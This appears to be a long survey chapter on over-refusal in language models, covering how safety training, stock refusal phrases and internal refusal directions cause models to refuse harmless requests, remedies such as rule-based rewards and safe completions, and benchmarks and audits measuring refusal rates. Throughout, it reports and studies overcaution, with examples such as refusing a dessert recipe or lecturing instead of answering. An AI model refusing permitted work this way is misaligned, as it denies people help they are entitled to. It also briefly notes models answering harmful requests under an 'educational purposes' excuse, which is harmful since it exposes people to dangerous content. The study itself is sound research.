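Meta measured how safety data affected refusals in *Llama 2* (2023). It trained six versions on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, varying the safety data from none to all of about 100,000 examples. As safety data increased, the share of refusals on 210 harmless prompts written to look dangerous rose from 15% to 27%. On ordinary prompts, the share of wrongful refusals never exceeded about 0.05%. The 15% rate with no safety data suggests that other parts of training also contributed.

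Llama 2 refused to give a recipe for a sweet called "Christmas crack", and told a user who wanted to make a "bomb drink" for a party that doing so was illegal and potentially dangerous. When asked what the dessert "sex in a pan" tastes like, the version trained on the most safety data warned against sexual activity with a pan.

The name of a group can also be a cue. One user asked whether the Republican Party's symbol is an elephant because its members are "fat and lazy". Llama 2 normally explained that the symbol came from a cartoon by Thomas Nast. When Meta placed a safety instruction before the question, the model lectured the user about stereotypes and left out the history. Meta was using such instructions to generate safer training answers, but restricted them to adversarial prompts after finding that they increased false refusals when applied to harmless ones.

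### Stock refusals and surface cues

Most refusals in safety training data open with a stock sentence such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and then give a reason. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested whether the stock sentence contributes to over-refusal. Kim and Kim fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 refusals of harmful prompts, and varied only the form of the refusals. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on one set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and one set of harmful requests.

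| Form of the refusals in training | Harmless look-alikes answered (%) | Harmful requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence, then explanation | 39 | 2 |
| Stock sentence only | 48 | 2 |
| Explanation, then stock sentence | 60 | 4 |
| Explanation only | 71 | 6 |
| Explanation that names the requested action | 80 | 5 |

A model trained on explanations alone still refused most harmful requests, for example by replying that blowing up a house is illegal and dangerous. Its resistance to disguised harmful requests was about the same. The stock refusal sentence seems to make models refuse harmless requests partly because its wording never changes. Using fifteen variations of it raised the share of harmless requests answered, among those that resemble harmful ones, from 39% to 55%. Replacing it with "Thank you for asking!", which refuses nothing, raised the share only to 44%.

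Kim and Kim also attached the stock sentence only to training prompts that contained a particular word, then tested 50 harmless questions containing that word. For "shoot", the share answered fell from 88% to 72%, but it stayed at 88–90% when they had attached the sentence to other words instead. This is good evidence that a model can tie refusal to a word. For "kill", the share fell only from 82% to 76%, or three questions. For "money", it fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% when they had targeted any of the other words, so most of the drop was not specific to "money".

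*Think Before Refusal* (2025) found that Llama 2 refused fewer harmless prompts when more of its training examples included reasoning about the request before the refusal.

Harmless wording can also trigger refusals. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) removed the harmful parts of training prompts. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about retrieving documents legally. Before safety training, a Llama 3 model refused 4% of these cleaned prompts. After training on a mixture of harmful and harmless examples, it refused 71%. When the team rewrote the cleaned prompts to be much less like the originals, the rate fell to 45%. The model therefore refused harmless prompts more often when they closely resembled its training data.

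Kim and Kim used supervised fine-tuning, as Xue and colleagues did in this test, so neither result depends on human comparisons or a reward model. RLHF can cause over-refusal, as OpenAI's first policy shows, but so can any training method whose examples leave out harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

### One internal representation or several

If a model refuses the Python question for the same internal reason that it refuses a request for a bomb, making it less cautious in general would affect both. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that whether a model refused depended largely on a single direction in its internal activity, meaning a pattern that can be stronger or weaker.

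Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, tested whether this holds for other kinds of refusal. In three open models, they compared 11 categories, including refusals of dangerous requests, questions with missing information, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. Each category had its own direction. The similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

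Yet strengthening any of these directions had nearly the same effect. The models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the directions differed mainly in how they made the models refuse, for example by citing a policy or asking for more information. A closer analysis found that many kinds of refusal share a core of internal features, while other features are specific to particular topics or styles. Because of this shared core, strengthening one direction mostly makes a model more cautious in general.

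A general control cannot teach a model to distinguish stopping a program from killing a person. But the model may already represent part of that distinction. Chen and colleagues found that harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes formed visibly separate groups in the middle layers of Llama 2, but overlapped more in later layers, closer to the output. This evidence is only suggestive, because they judged the separation from two-dimensional plots, which can hide differences the model still uses.

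### Adding harmless look-alikes

The most direct remedy is to add the missing cases to the training data, such as the Python question with a helpful answer. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta did this for its next generation of models by collecting "borderline prompts" that resembled adversarial ones and training the models to answer them helpfully.

How closely the examples match can matter more than how many there are. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 general instructions with 248 harmless examples made from their cleaned prompts. The results below use the same Llama 3 model, and the last two rows come from reinforcement learning that used an automatic rule as the reward.

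| Training | Harmless examples | Hard look-alikes refused (%) | Harmful requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 17 | 86 |
| Supervised | General | 100 | 1 |
| Supervised | Matched | 59 | 8 |
| Reinforcement learning | General | 98 | 8 |
| Reinforcement learning | Matched | 57 | 25 |

The matched examples clearly reduced over-refusal, but the model still refused far more harmless requests that resembled harmful ones than it did before safety training. It also answered more harmful requests, especially after reinforcement learning. The baseline was unusually poor, since the supervised model trained with general examples refused 96% of school mathematics problems. The team detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, so it counted a harmful request as answered whenever the reply lacked one.

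This remedy can be used with human feedback, because raters can compare answers to harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones just as they compare answers to dangerous prompts. The main drawback is that someone has to anticipate these harmless prompts and collect new examples when the safety policy changes. Xue and colleagues had a language model write the examples in their experiment, which is cheaper but may leave some harmful intent in them.

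### Putting explicit rules in the reward

In Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues had an AI judge harm from written principles but kept human comparisons for helpfulness. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to those trained on human judgements of harm. The team had told these crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, which shows that clearer instructions can also change what people reward.

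Mu and colleagues argued that principles such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leave too much to the AI's discretion. Their rule-based rewards work in four steps:

1. People write a policy that assigns each type of request a type of response. The Python question belongs with requests that the model should answer.
2. They break the policy into simple statements, such as "the response contains a refusal" or "the response is judgemental".
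3. A language model estimates the probability, φ, that each statement is true of an answer.
4. A weighted sum of these probabilities is added to the score from a reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness:

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

A simple fitting procedure sets the weights, w, so that answers that follow the policy score above those that break it. Suppose the helpfulness model scores a useful answer to the Python question at 2 points and a refusal at 1.9. If the rules subtract 3 points for refusing, the gap grows from 0.1 to 3.1. Unlike a reward model trained on comparisons, the rules penalise such a refusal even if no rater saw one like it.

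OpenAI researchers who knew the policy well then judged answers to 283 harmless and 70 harmful prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer.

| Feedback used in training | Harmless requests answered (%) | Answers free of unsafe content (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human, helpfulness only | 98.1 | 93.6 |
| Human, helpfulness and safety | 84.7 | 100.0 |
| Human helpfulness plus rules | 97.0 | 97.3 |

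The human safety comparisons here are the corrected set, so the rules removed most of the over-refusal that remained after the correction. But the model trained with the rules also produced some unsafe content. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, about 4% of its answers broke the policy, compared with 0.2% for the model trained on human safety comparisons.

The method needed only 518 human-labelled answers, which the team used to tune the grader's instructions. It also depended on a capable grader. The largest one judged the statements correctly 94% of the time, and the smallest only 44%. Mu and colleagues warn that letting a language model judge answers reduces human supervision and can magnify the grader's biases. Rules are also harder to write for qualities such as an essay's coherence.

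### Judging the answer instead of the request

Rule-based rewards still start from a decision about whether the model should answer a request. OpenAI changed this for GPT-5 in 2025. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that a request often does not reveal the user's intent. OpenAI's earlier o3 model gave full technical details when asked how to ignite a firework charge remotely, but refused when the same question sounded slightly more suspicious.

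Training for safe completions first uses examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without risky detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores each response by

reward = helpfulness × safety

with both scores between 0 and 1. A full answer to the Python question might score 1 for both and earn 1, while a bare refusal with a helpfulness of 0.1 earns only 0.1. For dangerous technical instructions, a detailed answer with a safety score of 0 earns nothing however helpful it is. A safe overview with a helpfulness of 0.6 earns 0.6.

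The team trained two otherwise matched models, one with refusal training and one with safe completions, and tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on requests with unclear intent. It was about as safe on harmless and malicious requests overall, though slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity. In a separate test on 2,000 prompts, human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, and 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%.

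These results support the method but are only indirect evidence about over-refusal. The study reports a small gain in helpfulness on harmless prompts but doesn't report how many of those prompts each model refused. The automatic helpfulness scores also exclude unsafe answers.

Safe completions differ from ordinary human feedback because a written policy defines what is safe, rather than raters' preferences. They can replace a refusal with an answer that still leaves out what the user needs. In the firework example, GPT-5 withheld the electrical specifications and suggested consulting safety standards and the manufacturer. That is sensible if the user might be planning an attack, but a licensed technician would have to find the figures elsewhere.

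## How often models refuse harmless requests

The over-refusal rate alone cannot describe how well a model decides what to refuse. It needs a counterpart, the harmful compliance rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model answers with unsafe content. Researchers who count only refusals can use a single score, Youden's J:

J = share of harmful requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

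J is 1 for a model that refuses every harmful request and no harmless ones, and 0 for a model that refuses both kinds equally often, whether it refuses nearly everything or nearly nothing.

An overall refusal rate doesn't show how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose two models each receive 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. Model A refuses 95 of the harmful requests and 5 of the harmless ones, while model B refuses 50 of each. Both refuse half of what they receive, but J, the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones, is 0.9 for model A and 0 for model B.

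J gives both errors equal weight, which may not suit ordinary use. If 10 in 10,000 requests are harmful, model A refuses about 500 harmless requests and nine or ten harmful ones. J also treats refusal as the only correct response to a harmful request, although a model can sometimes respond safely without refusing, for example by correcting the premise of a racist question.

### How XSTest and OR-Bench choose their prompts

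*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten harmless questions, 25 of each of ten types. Some contain a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"). Others place violence in a video game, ask for a definition, or request private details about a fictional character. Another 200 questions are harmful near-copies, in which "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". The researchers read every response themselves and separated full refusals from partial ones, such as a response that warned against killing time at the airport but then suggested ways to pass it.

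The original results, now of historical interest, cover three models from 2023:

| Model | Harmless questions fully refused (%) | Partly refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38.0 | 21.6 |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14.0 | 15.6 |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Mistral 7B, safety prompt | 9.6 | 9.2 |
| GPT-4 | 6.4 | 2.0 |

Removing the system prompt cut Llama 2's full refusals by more than half without retraining. Mistral rarely refused harmless questions, but without a safety prompt it complied with even the most unsafe ones. GPT-4 refused all but one of the harmful questions, and most of its false refusals were on questions about the private details of fictional characters. XSTest is now too easy to separate strong models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page, which has responses from 81 models, marks the test as saturated.

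*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to write its prompts. Mixtral, which has few safety restrictions, produced 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories and rewrote each one as five prompts meant to be harmless but likely to trigger a refusal. Three other models then voted on whether each rewrite was safe. The team estimated that about 2% of the prompts that passed were still harmful. The benchmark has 80,000 prompts judged harmless, including one about lawful ways to hide one's assets from other people, and about 600 harmful ones. A "hard" subset contains about 1,000 harmless prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused.

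On the hard subset, Claude 2.1 refused 99.8% of the harmless prompts, Llama 2 70B refused 96% and GPT-4o refused 6.7%. The refusal rate fell from 57% to 13% over successive versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the last version also refused only 62% of the harmful prompts. These figures are historical too, and the way the team chose the prompts inflates them. On the full set, Claude 2.1 refused 73%.

### An audit of open-weight models

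In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured both kinds of error in models that anyone can download. They collected over 7 million responses to OR-Bench, XSTest and two sets of prompts about demographic groups, ToxiGen and BOLD. An AI judge, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled each response as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance.

In one audit of 21 models, reported over-refusal rates on OR-Bench ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%. However, the full results list 22 models, and a few have rates below that range, such as Mistral-7B at 0.04%.

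| Model | Over-refusal, OR-Bench (%) | Harmful compliance, OR-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47 | 0.00 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12 | 0.30 |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70 | 11.70 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.04 | 13.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26 | 29.71 |

Llama-3-8B is near one extreme, refusing too much, and DeepSeek-R1-7B is near the other, refusing too little. When a prompt asked for reasons why pregnant women should let their partners make decisions for them, Llama refused and DeepSeek listed the benefits. But Llama also refused to help someone create a website for "debatable content" with a focus on free speech. Qwen-2.5-7B rarely refused harmless requests or answered harmful ones, so a small model can mostly avoid both errors. Airavata, an Indian model, made many errors of both kinds.

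A model's refusal rate on one test does not reliably predict its rate on another. Airavata refused half of the harmless ToxiGen prompts but had an over-refusal rate of only 1.6% on XSTest. The audit's XSTest figures are probably too low, though. They are all multiples of 1/450, which suggests that the researchers divided the number of refusals by all 450 questions instead of the 250 harmless ones. If so, Llama-3-8B's rate is about 7.6%, not the reported 4.2%.

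Mentioning a group was sometimes enough to trigger a refusal. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless ToxiGen prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latino people, compared with 8.6% of all harmless prompts in the set. When a user wrote that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish, Llama-3-8B replied that it could not give a response that might seem discriminatory.

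Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude that models protect disabled people less well than racial and religious groups, but their evidence is thin. Airavata produced unsafe content for 9% of harmful prompts about mental disability, its highest rate for any group, whereas DeepSeek-R1-7B had its lowest rate in the same category.

The audit's claim that refusal habits are stable within model families holds better for Qwen than for Llama. Over-refusal on OR-Bench stayed below 3% in all five Qwen models. The rates for Llama were 10.4% for Llama-2-7B, 11.1% for Llama-3-8B, 3.7% for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.3% for Llama-3.3-70B. The differences between families were not statistically significant, so the audit gives only weak support to the idea that a developer's training approach determines a model's refusal habits.

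### Do safer models refuse more harmless requests?

Cui and colleagues ranked models by how many harmful prompts they refused, then by how many harmless ones. The two rankings nearly matched, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 means the same order. They concluded that most models become safer by refusing more prompts of both kinds. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance (r = −0.032, where a strict trade-off would give a value near −1), and concluded that the two are independent.

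| | OR-Bench (2024) | Audit (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 32, commercial and open | 21 or 22, all open, mostly with 7–9 billion parameters |
| Harmless prompts | About 1,000 that large models had refused | The full set of about 80,000 |
| Measure of safety | Refusals of harmful prompts | Absence of unsafe content |
| Main judge | GPT-4 | Llama 3.3 70B |

How safety is measured probably matters most. If both rankings count refusals, a model that is generally reluctant to answer moves up in both. The audit weakens this link because it also gives credit for a safe answer to a harmful prompt. OR-Bench's hard subset strengthens the link because its prompts were selected partly on the basis of refusals by some of the tested models.

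But the audit's near-zero correlation depends heavily on one model, Airavata. Without it, the published rates give a correlation of about −0.38. A rank correlation, which is less sensitive to outliers, is about −0.32 even with Airavata included. Both suggest a modest trade-off, but with so few models, either could be due to chance.

Harmful compliance is also harder to judge than refusal. A second AI judge, from the Qwen family, agreed closely with the Llama judge on over-refusal rates (r = 0.990) but much less on harmful compliance (r = 0.356). Noisy measurements make any real correlation look weaker. One researcher reviewed 50 cases where the judges supposedly disagreed, and reported agreeing with the Llama judge in 47 and the Qwen judge in 41. The two figures can't both be right if the judges gave different labels in every case, because they would then add up to at most 50.

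A larger test supports the audit's findings. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) gave 72 models harmful and harmless instructions for a care robot and found no significant correlation between violations and over-refusal (−0.099). The average over-refusal rate was 11.9%. It was below 10% for 44 of the models but 33.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

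Both sides could be right, because a trade-off within each model may not appear in comparisons between models. Suppose a model gives every request a danger score and refuses those above a threshold. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for harmless requests and 2 for harmful ones. With a threshold of 1, the model refuses 16% of harmless requests and 84% of harmful ones. Raising the threshold to 2 cuts these figures to 2% and 50%, so the model refuses fewer harmless requests but answers more harmful ones. A model that separates the two kinds better, with harmful requests averaging 4, refuses 2% of harmless requests and 98% of harmful ones at the same threshold of 2. Comparisons between models reflect differences in both threshold and this ability to separate requests.

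Making a model refuse more harmful prompts can also make it refuse more harmless ones. When Cui and colleagues added a system prompt that asked for helpful and safe answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused about 35 percentage points more of the harmful prompts and 55 points more of the harmless ones. The trade-off was better for Mistral Large, which refused about 20 points more of the harmful prompts and 10 points more of the harmless ones. Meta found a similar effect in training Llama 2, where extra safety data increased false refusals.

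A decisive study would vary only the safety training of several models and measure harmful compliance and over-refusal on prompts not selected for being refused. It would count refusals and unsafe content separately, with people checking the labels. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) applies part of this design to one model, Qwen3-8B, measuring both errors on XSTest as the mix of safety data and the length of training change. If one error fell as the other rose within most models, but the two did not show this pattern across models, both earlier findings would hold.

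### Identical biology prompts, very different refusal rates

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested whether models respond to the risk of a request or merely to its subject. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts about computational protein design. Within a set, the task stays the same but the target changes from a harmless human protein ("benign") to one from a dangerous pathogen ("borderline"), and then to a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism ("dual-use"). In May 2026 they gave all 141 prompts to 19 models, five times each, and used AI judges to classify the responses.

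Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model included for comparison, to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. A separate set of 15 prompts requested clearly harmful help with no legitimate purpose. The table gives two values of J: the first counts refusals of dual-use prompts as correct, and the second counts refusals of the clearly harmful prompts as correct.

| Model | All 141 prompts refused (%) | Benign refused (%) | Dual-use refused (%) | J, dual-use | J, clearly harmful |
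|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6 | 91.5 | 95.3 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9 | 76.6 | 100.0 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0 | 33.3 | 100.0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8 | 57.9 | 87.7 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3 | 3.0 | 81.7 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8 | 3.8 | 17.0 | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Kimi K2.6 refused the most but hardly distinguished between risk levels, much like the invented model B. Grok 4.20 had the best J on both counts, although it ranked seventh for overall refusals.

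Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's results show how much J depends on what counts as a harmful request. The model refused 96% of the clearly harmful prompts but only 17% of the dual-use ones, and gave partial help with most of the rest. It is unclear whether this is a failure, because the dual-use prompts describe legitimate research and no experts reviewed which of them a model should refuse.

The models' refusal rates for benign and dual-use prompts have a rank correlation of about 0.88, almost the same as in OR-Bench. This supports the view that much of the apparent link between safety and over-refusal arises because both are measured by counting refusals. However, the prompts within each set are nearly identical, which would also raise the correlation.

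### Refusals that may not come from the model

After adjusting for task and risk level, Weidener and colleagues found that the odds of refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for other companies' models, though the estimate is rough (95% interval 5.7 to 78). They attribute the difference to the access path, which includes the model and any filters that check requests or responses, and not specifically to the model's weights.

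Several observations are consistent with a filter causing the refusals by Anthropic's models. Safety policy was the main reason in 99.8% of them, apparently expressed in a few standard forms, and all refusals of the clearly harmful prompts arrived as content-filter notices. In a test of four alternative system prompts on a smaller set of questions, two Claude models refused every borderline and dual-use prompt under all four, while overall refusal rates for three models from other companies varied by 27 to 87 percentage points. This does not prove that a filter was responsible, because a very firmly trained model could behave the same way.

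Anthropic's later products illustrate the distinction. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, the two products are the same model, but Fable has added classifiers. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi quotes an Anthropic announcement saying that flagged requests to Fable 5 visibly fall back to an older model, Opus 4.8.

Such filters may have caused some of the refusals in RefusalBench, so the case for blaming RLHF for its high refusal rates is considerably weaker. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33% of benign prompts and Opus 4.7 refused 77%, an increase that could reflect new training, a stricter filter or both. The later Opus 4.8 is at 57% on Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench* leaderboard, although two of the three judges had changed by then. Separating the causes would require running the prompts on the same weights with the filters switched off. Al Hasan and Biswas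 avoided the problem by running open models themselves, but their results still reflect all of post-training, not just RLHF.

### Health questions

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) adapted OR-Bench's method to health in *Health-ORSC-Bench*. They took 2,306 harmful prompts from existing datasets, used Kimi K2 to rewrite them as harmless ones, and kept the 31,920 rewrites that at least four of seven moderation models classified as safe. The categories include self-harm, drug abuse and medical misinformation.

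The team tested 30 models and reported results mainly for a hard subset of 1,000 prompts. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, refused 81% of them. GPT-5 refused 67%, Claude Opus 4.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 47% and Alibaba's Qwen-Max 0.1%. Four of the five models specialised for medicine refused fewer than 15%, but they also refused fewer harmful prompts.

These rates are a poor estimate of how often a patient would be refused, because the hard subset contains only prompts that at least 10 of the same 30 models had refused. The average refusal rate therefore had to be at least 33%, and it was 42%. Comparing the models with each other is more informative, though the result also depends on which models were used to select the prompts.

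Some of the prompts are also odd and may not be harmless. One asks for a way of "reframing dermoscopy hues so they buttress an illusory melanocytic story", which could mean altering the colours in skin images to support a false diagnosis. Fifteen models refused it. Human reviewers checked the categories of a sample of the original harmful prompts, but they did not check whether the rewrites were safe.

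Zhang and colleagues detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, which can misclassify a response that declines one part of a request and answers the rest. GPT, Claude and Gemini models had high refusal rates on the hard subset, yet an AI judge rated a large share of their responses to it as partial or full answers. This overlap suggests some of the recorded refusals were the kind of safe completion that OpenAI now trains for.

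### What developers report about current models

Developers publish their own comparisons in system cards, the safety reports released with new models. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5, released in 2026, has "among the lowest over-refusal rates on benign requests of any recent model" and still responds harmlessly to most single-turn harmful requests. When Anthropic tested cybersecurity requests in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

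These comparisons come from the company's own tests, so a low refusal rate in them does not predict a low rate on specialised biology prompts. The model's refusal rate also leaves out requests blocked by the classifiers around it. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model has stronger cyber capabilities, and it expects the classifiers to keep blocking some harmless or borderline uses. They produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

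## Other languages, long conversations and agent work

Developers have collected much of their feedback on short exchanges in English, so it is uncertain how well behaviour learned through RLHF carries over to other settings. The best-known experiment testing this on new prompts had fairly encouraging results.

### How well RLHF carries over to new prompts

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model: a supervised model, the same model after RLHF, and the supervised model with a reward model picking the best of 16 answers. In one task, the models learned to summarise Reddit posts and were tested on news articles. In the other, they learned to follow general instructions and were tested on prompts from other datasets and requests that combined several steps. GPT-4 judged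 how often the models' answers beat reference answers.

RLHF produced better answers than supervised fine-tuning on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. But the two summarisation models' performance dropped by about the same amount when they were tested on news, so the RLHF model still did better but was no more robust to the change. The RLHF model's performance dropped clearly less only on the multi-step requests, which differed most from the training prompts. Kirk and colleagues call the results mixed once they account for how well each model did on familiar prompts.

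The reward model also generalised well. It predicted 75.8% of people's choices between Reddit summaries and 71.6% between news summaries, on which people agreed with one another less. But when asked to summarise the same post 16 times, the RLHF model wrote much more similar summaries than the supervised model did, and a stronger KL penalty made them even more similar.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras repeated the summarising test with newer models and more training methods in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026). The table shows the share of summaries by Llama 3.1 8B that an AI judge preferred to human-written ones. All training used only Reddit data. PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm that Kirk and colleagues used.

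| Training | Reddit posts (%) | News articles (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 16.0 | 29.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.6 | 36.1 | 23.5 |
| Then DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 | 31.8 |
| Then PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 | −15.4 |
| Then GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 3.8 |

DPO, PPO and GRPO did almost equally well on news summaries, and all three beat supervised fine-tuning by over 20 points. Karouzos and colleagues emphasise the gap between Reddit and news results, and conclude that DPO over-specialises while GRPO does not. But GRPO's gap is small mainly because it barely improved the Reddit summaries. The gain on news also depends on the model. For OLMo 3, PPO and GRPO added only about 3 and 4 points.

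The team's figures suggest that learning to refuse requests about cybercrime carries over to requests about violence, although the team claims it does not. When GRPO trained Llama against a reward model for cybercrime, the share of safe answers rose from 38% to 44% on cybercrime and from 33% to 40% on violence. Little refusal carried over because the model had learned little. Training OLMo 3 on cybercrime comparisons with KTO raised the share of safe answers much more, from 36% to 75% on cybercrime and from 48% to 76% on violence.

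An AI judge can also miss that a model's answers don't suit the new setting. Models trained on answers from a forum for engineers seemed to do about as well on cooking questions. One of them explained that vegetables under a roasting turkey soak up fat and help prevent oven fires. When researchers told the judge to penalise answers in the wrong style, the DPO model's win rate fell from 61% to 58%.

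### Is reinforcement learning the reason?

*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether reinforcement learning itself carries over to new tasks better than supervised fine-tuning, or has simply had better data. The study used mathematics problems with checkable answers, so its results do not directly concern human feedback. Reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on 12 tests outside mathematics from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning on the same problems did less well.

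However, reinforcement learning had used eight attempts at each problem, while supervised fine-tuning had used one correct solution. Supervised fine-tuning did as well as reinforcement learning when the team trained it on as many attempts, about 138,000. It did even better when 90% of the attempts came from the model already trained with reinforcement learning and 10% from a larger model. The range of answers in the training data seems to matter more than the training method, although reinforcement learning helped produce the best data.

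Answer format may explain part of the original difference. One of the fine-tuned models scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, far below chance for a test whose questions mostly have ten options. It probably did not give its answers in the required format.

Training in one area can also improve a model's skills in others while making its behaviour less safe. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned base models on about 20,000 worked mathematics solutions. A 14-billion-parameter model improved little outside mathematics after one pass through the data, but after eight passes its score on a programming test had risen from 37.5% to 55.1%. The trained models also became more likely to answer harmful requests, sometimes after reasoning that the answer was "for educational purposes". The base models had received no preference training, so the study does not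 show that training on mathematics erased behaviour learned from raters.

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) points to the same role for coverage. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and proves that the difference between a policy's performance on its training data and on new data shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the amount of data. Four times as much data therefore halves the bound. The proof requires the data to cover the relevant features, and more comparisons of English chat would not cover features that appear only in other languages or when a model uses tools.

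### Other languages

InstructGPT's ability to follow instructions carried over to French, but refusals learned in English may not carry over as well, and even a partial loss can matter. Suppose a model refuses 10% of harmful requests in every language before safety training, and training in English adds 5 to the log-odds of refusal in English. The model then refuses 94% of harmful requests in English. If 60% of that increase in log-odds carries over to Swahili, the model refuses 69% in Swahili, and if only 30% does, it refuses 33%.

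Incomplete transfer would also reduce over-refusal. If the same training raised the refusal rate on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones from 1% to 20% in English, a 60% transfer would raise it to only about 6% in Swahili. The model would seem more helpful in Swahili partly because it was less cautious there. A fair comparison uses the same harmful and harmless requests in each language and reports both error rates. It also needs a judge who understands the language, since a search for stock English phrases would count a refusal in Swahili as an answer.

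Hou and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that training can affect performance in another language unevenly. Reinforcement learning on mathematics slightly raised the score on C-Eval, a set of exam questions in Chinese, from 40.1% to 43.6%. Two supervised models scored 28.2% and 53.8%, although their training data differed only in the proportion of solutions that came from each of two source models. These scores measure knowledge and reasoning, not safety, and answer format may again explain part of the difference.

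A good answer can also require local knowledge. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), ChatGPT refers people who express suicidal intent to the 988 crisis line in the United States, to Samaritans in the United Kingdom, and to an international directory elsewhere. A model that had learned from examples written for Americans to mention a crisis line, but not to choose one by country, might give a number that does not work where the user lives.

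People who want to defeat a model's safeguards also exploit unfamiliar languages, long conversations and tools, but these weaknesses can affect ordinary users too.

### Long conversations

Comparisons of single replies contain little information about the hundredth reply in a conversation. OLMo 3's preference data, for example, included few conversations with more than one turn. A long conversation also gives the model a lot of recent text to follow, including its own earlier replies, and few of its safety training examples will have looked like that.

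In the August 2025 statement, OpenAI said its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but after many messages it might give an answer the safeguards should have prevented. The statement did not include failure rates or identify which part of training was responsible.

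Longer conversations would contain more failures even if the safeguards did not weaken. If each reply has an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe reply is about 5% in five replies and 39% in 50. OpenAI described a worse problem, in which the risk per reply also rises as the conversation continues. To measure that increase, researchers would have to put the same request at different points in otherwise similar conversations and compare the replies.

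According to The Decoder, OpenAI has since said that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, and that its responses about suicide met the company's standards 91% of the time, up from 77%. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that further updates improved "safe-response performance" in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm, and by 16% for harm to others.

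The 2026 report does not give the starting rates, but the 50% figure sets an upper limit on them. If it is a relative increase in the share of safe responses, that share was at most two-thirds before the update, or at most half if it means 50 percentage points. Either way, the earlier model failed at least a third of these cases. The cases were deliberately difficult, so this does not contradict the 95% figure from a different test, and neither figure estimates how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

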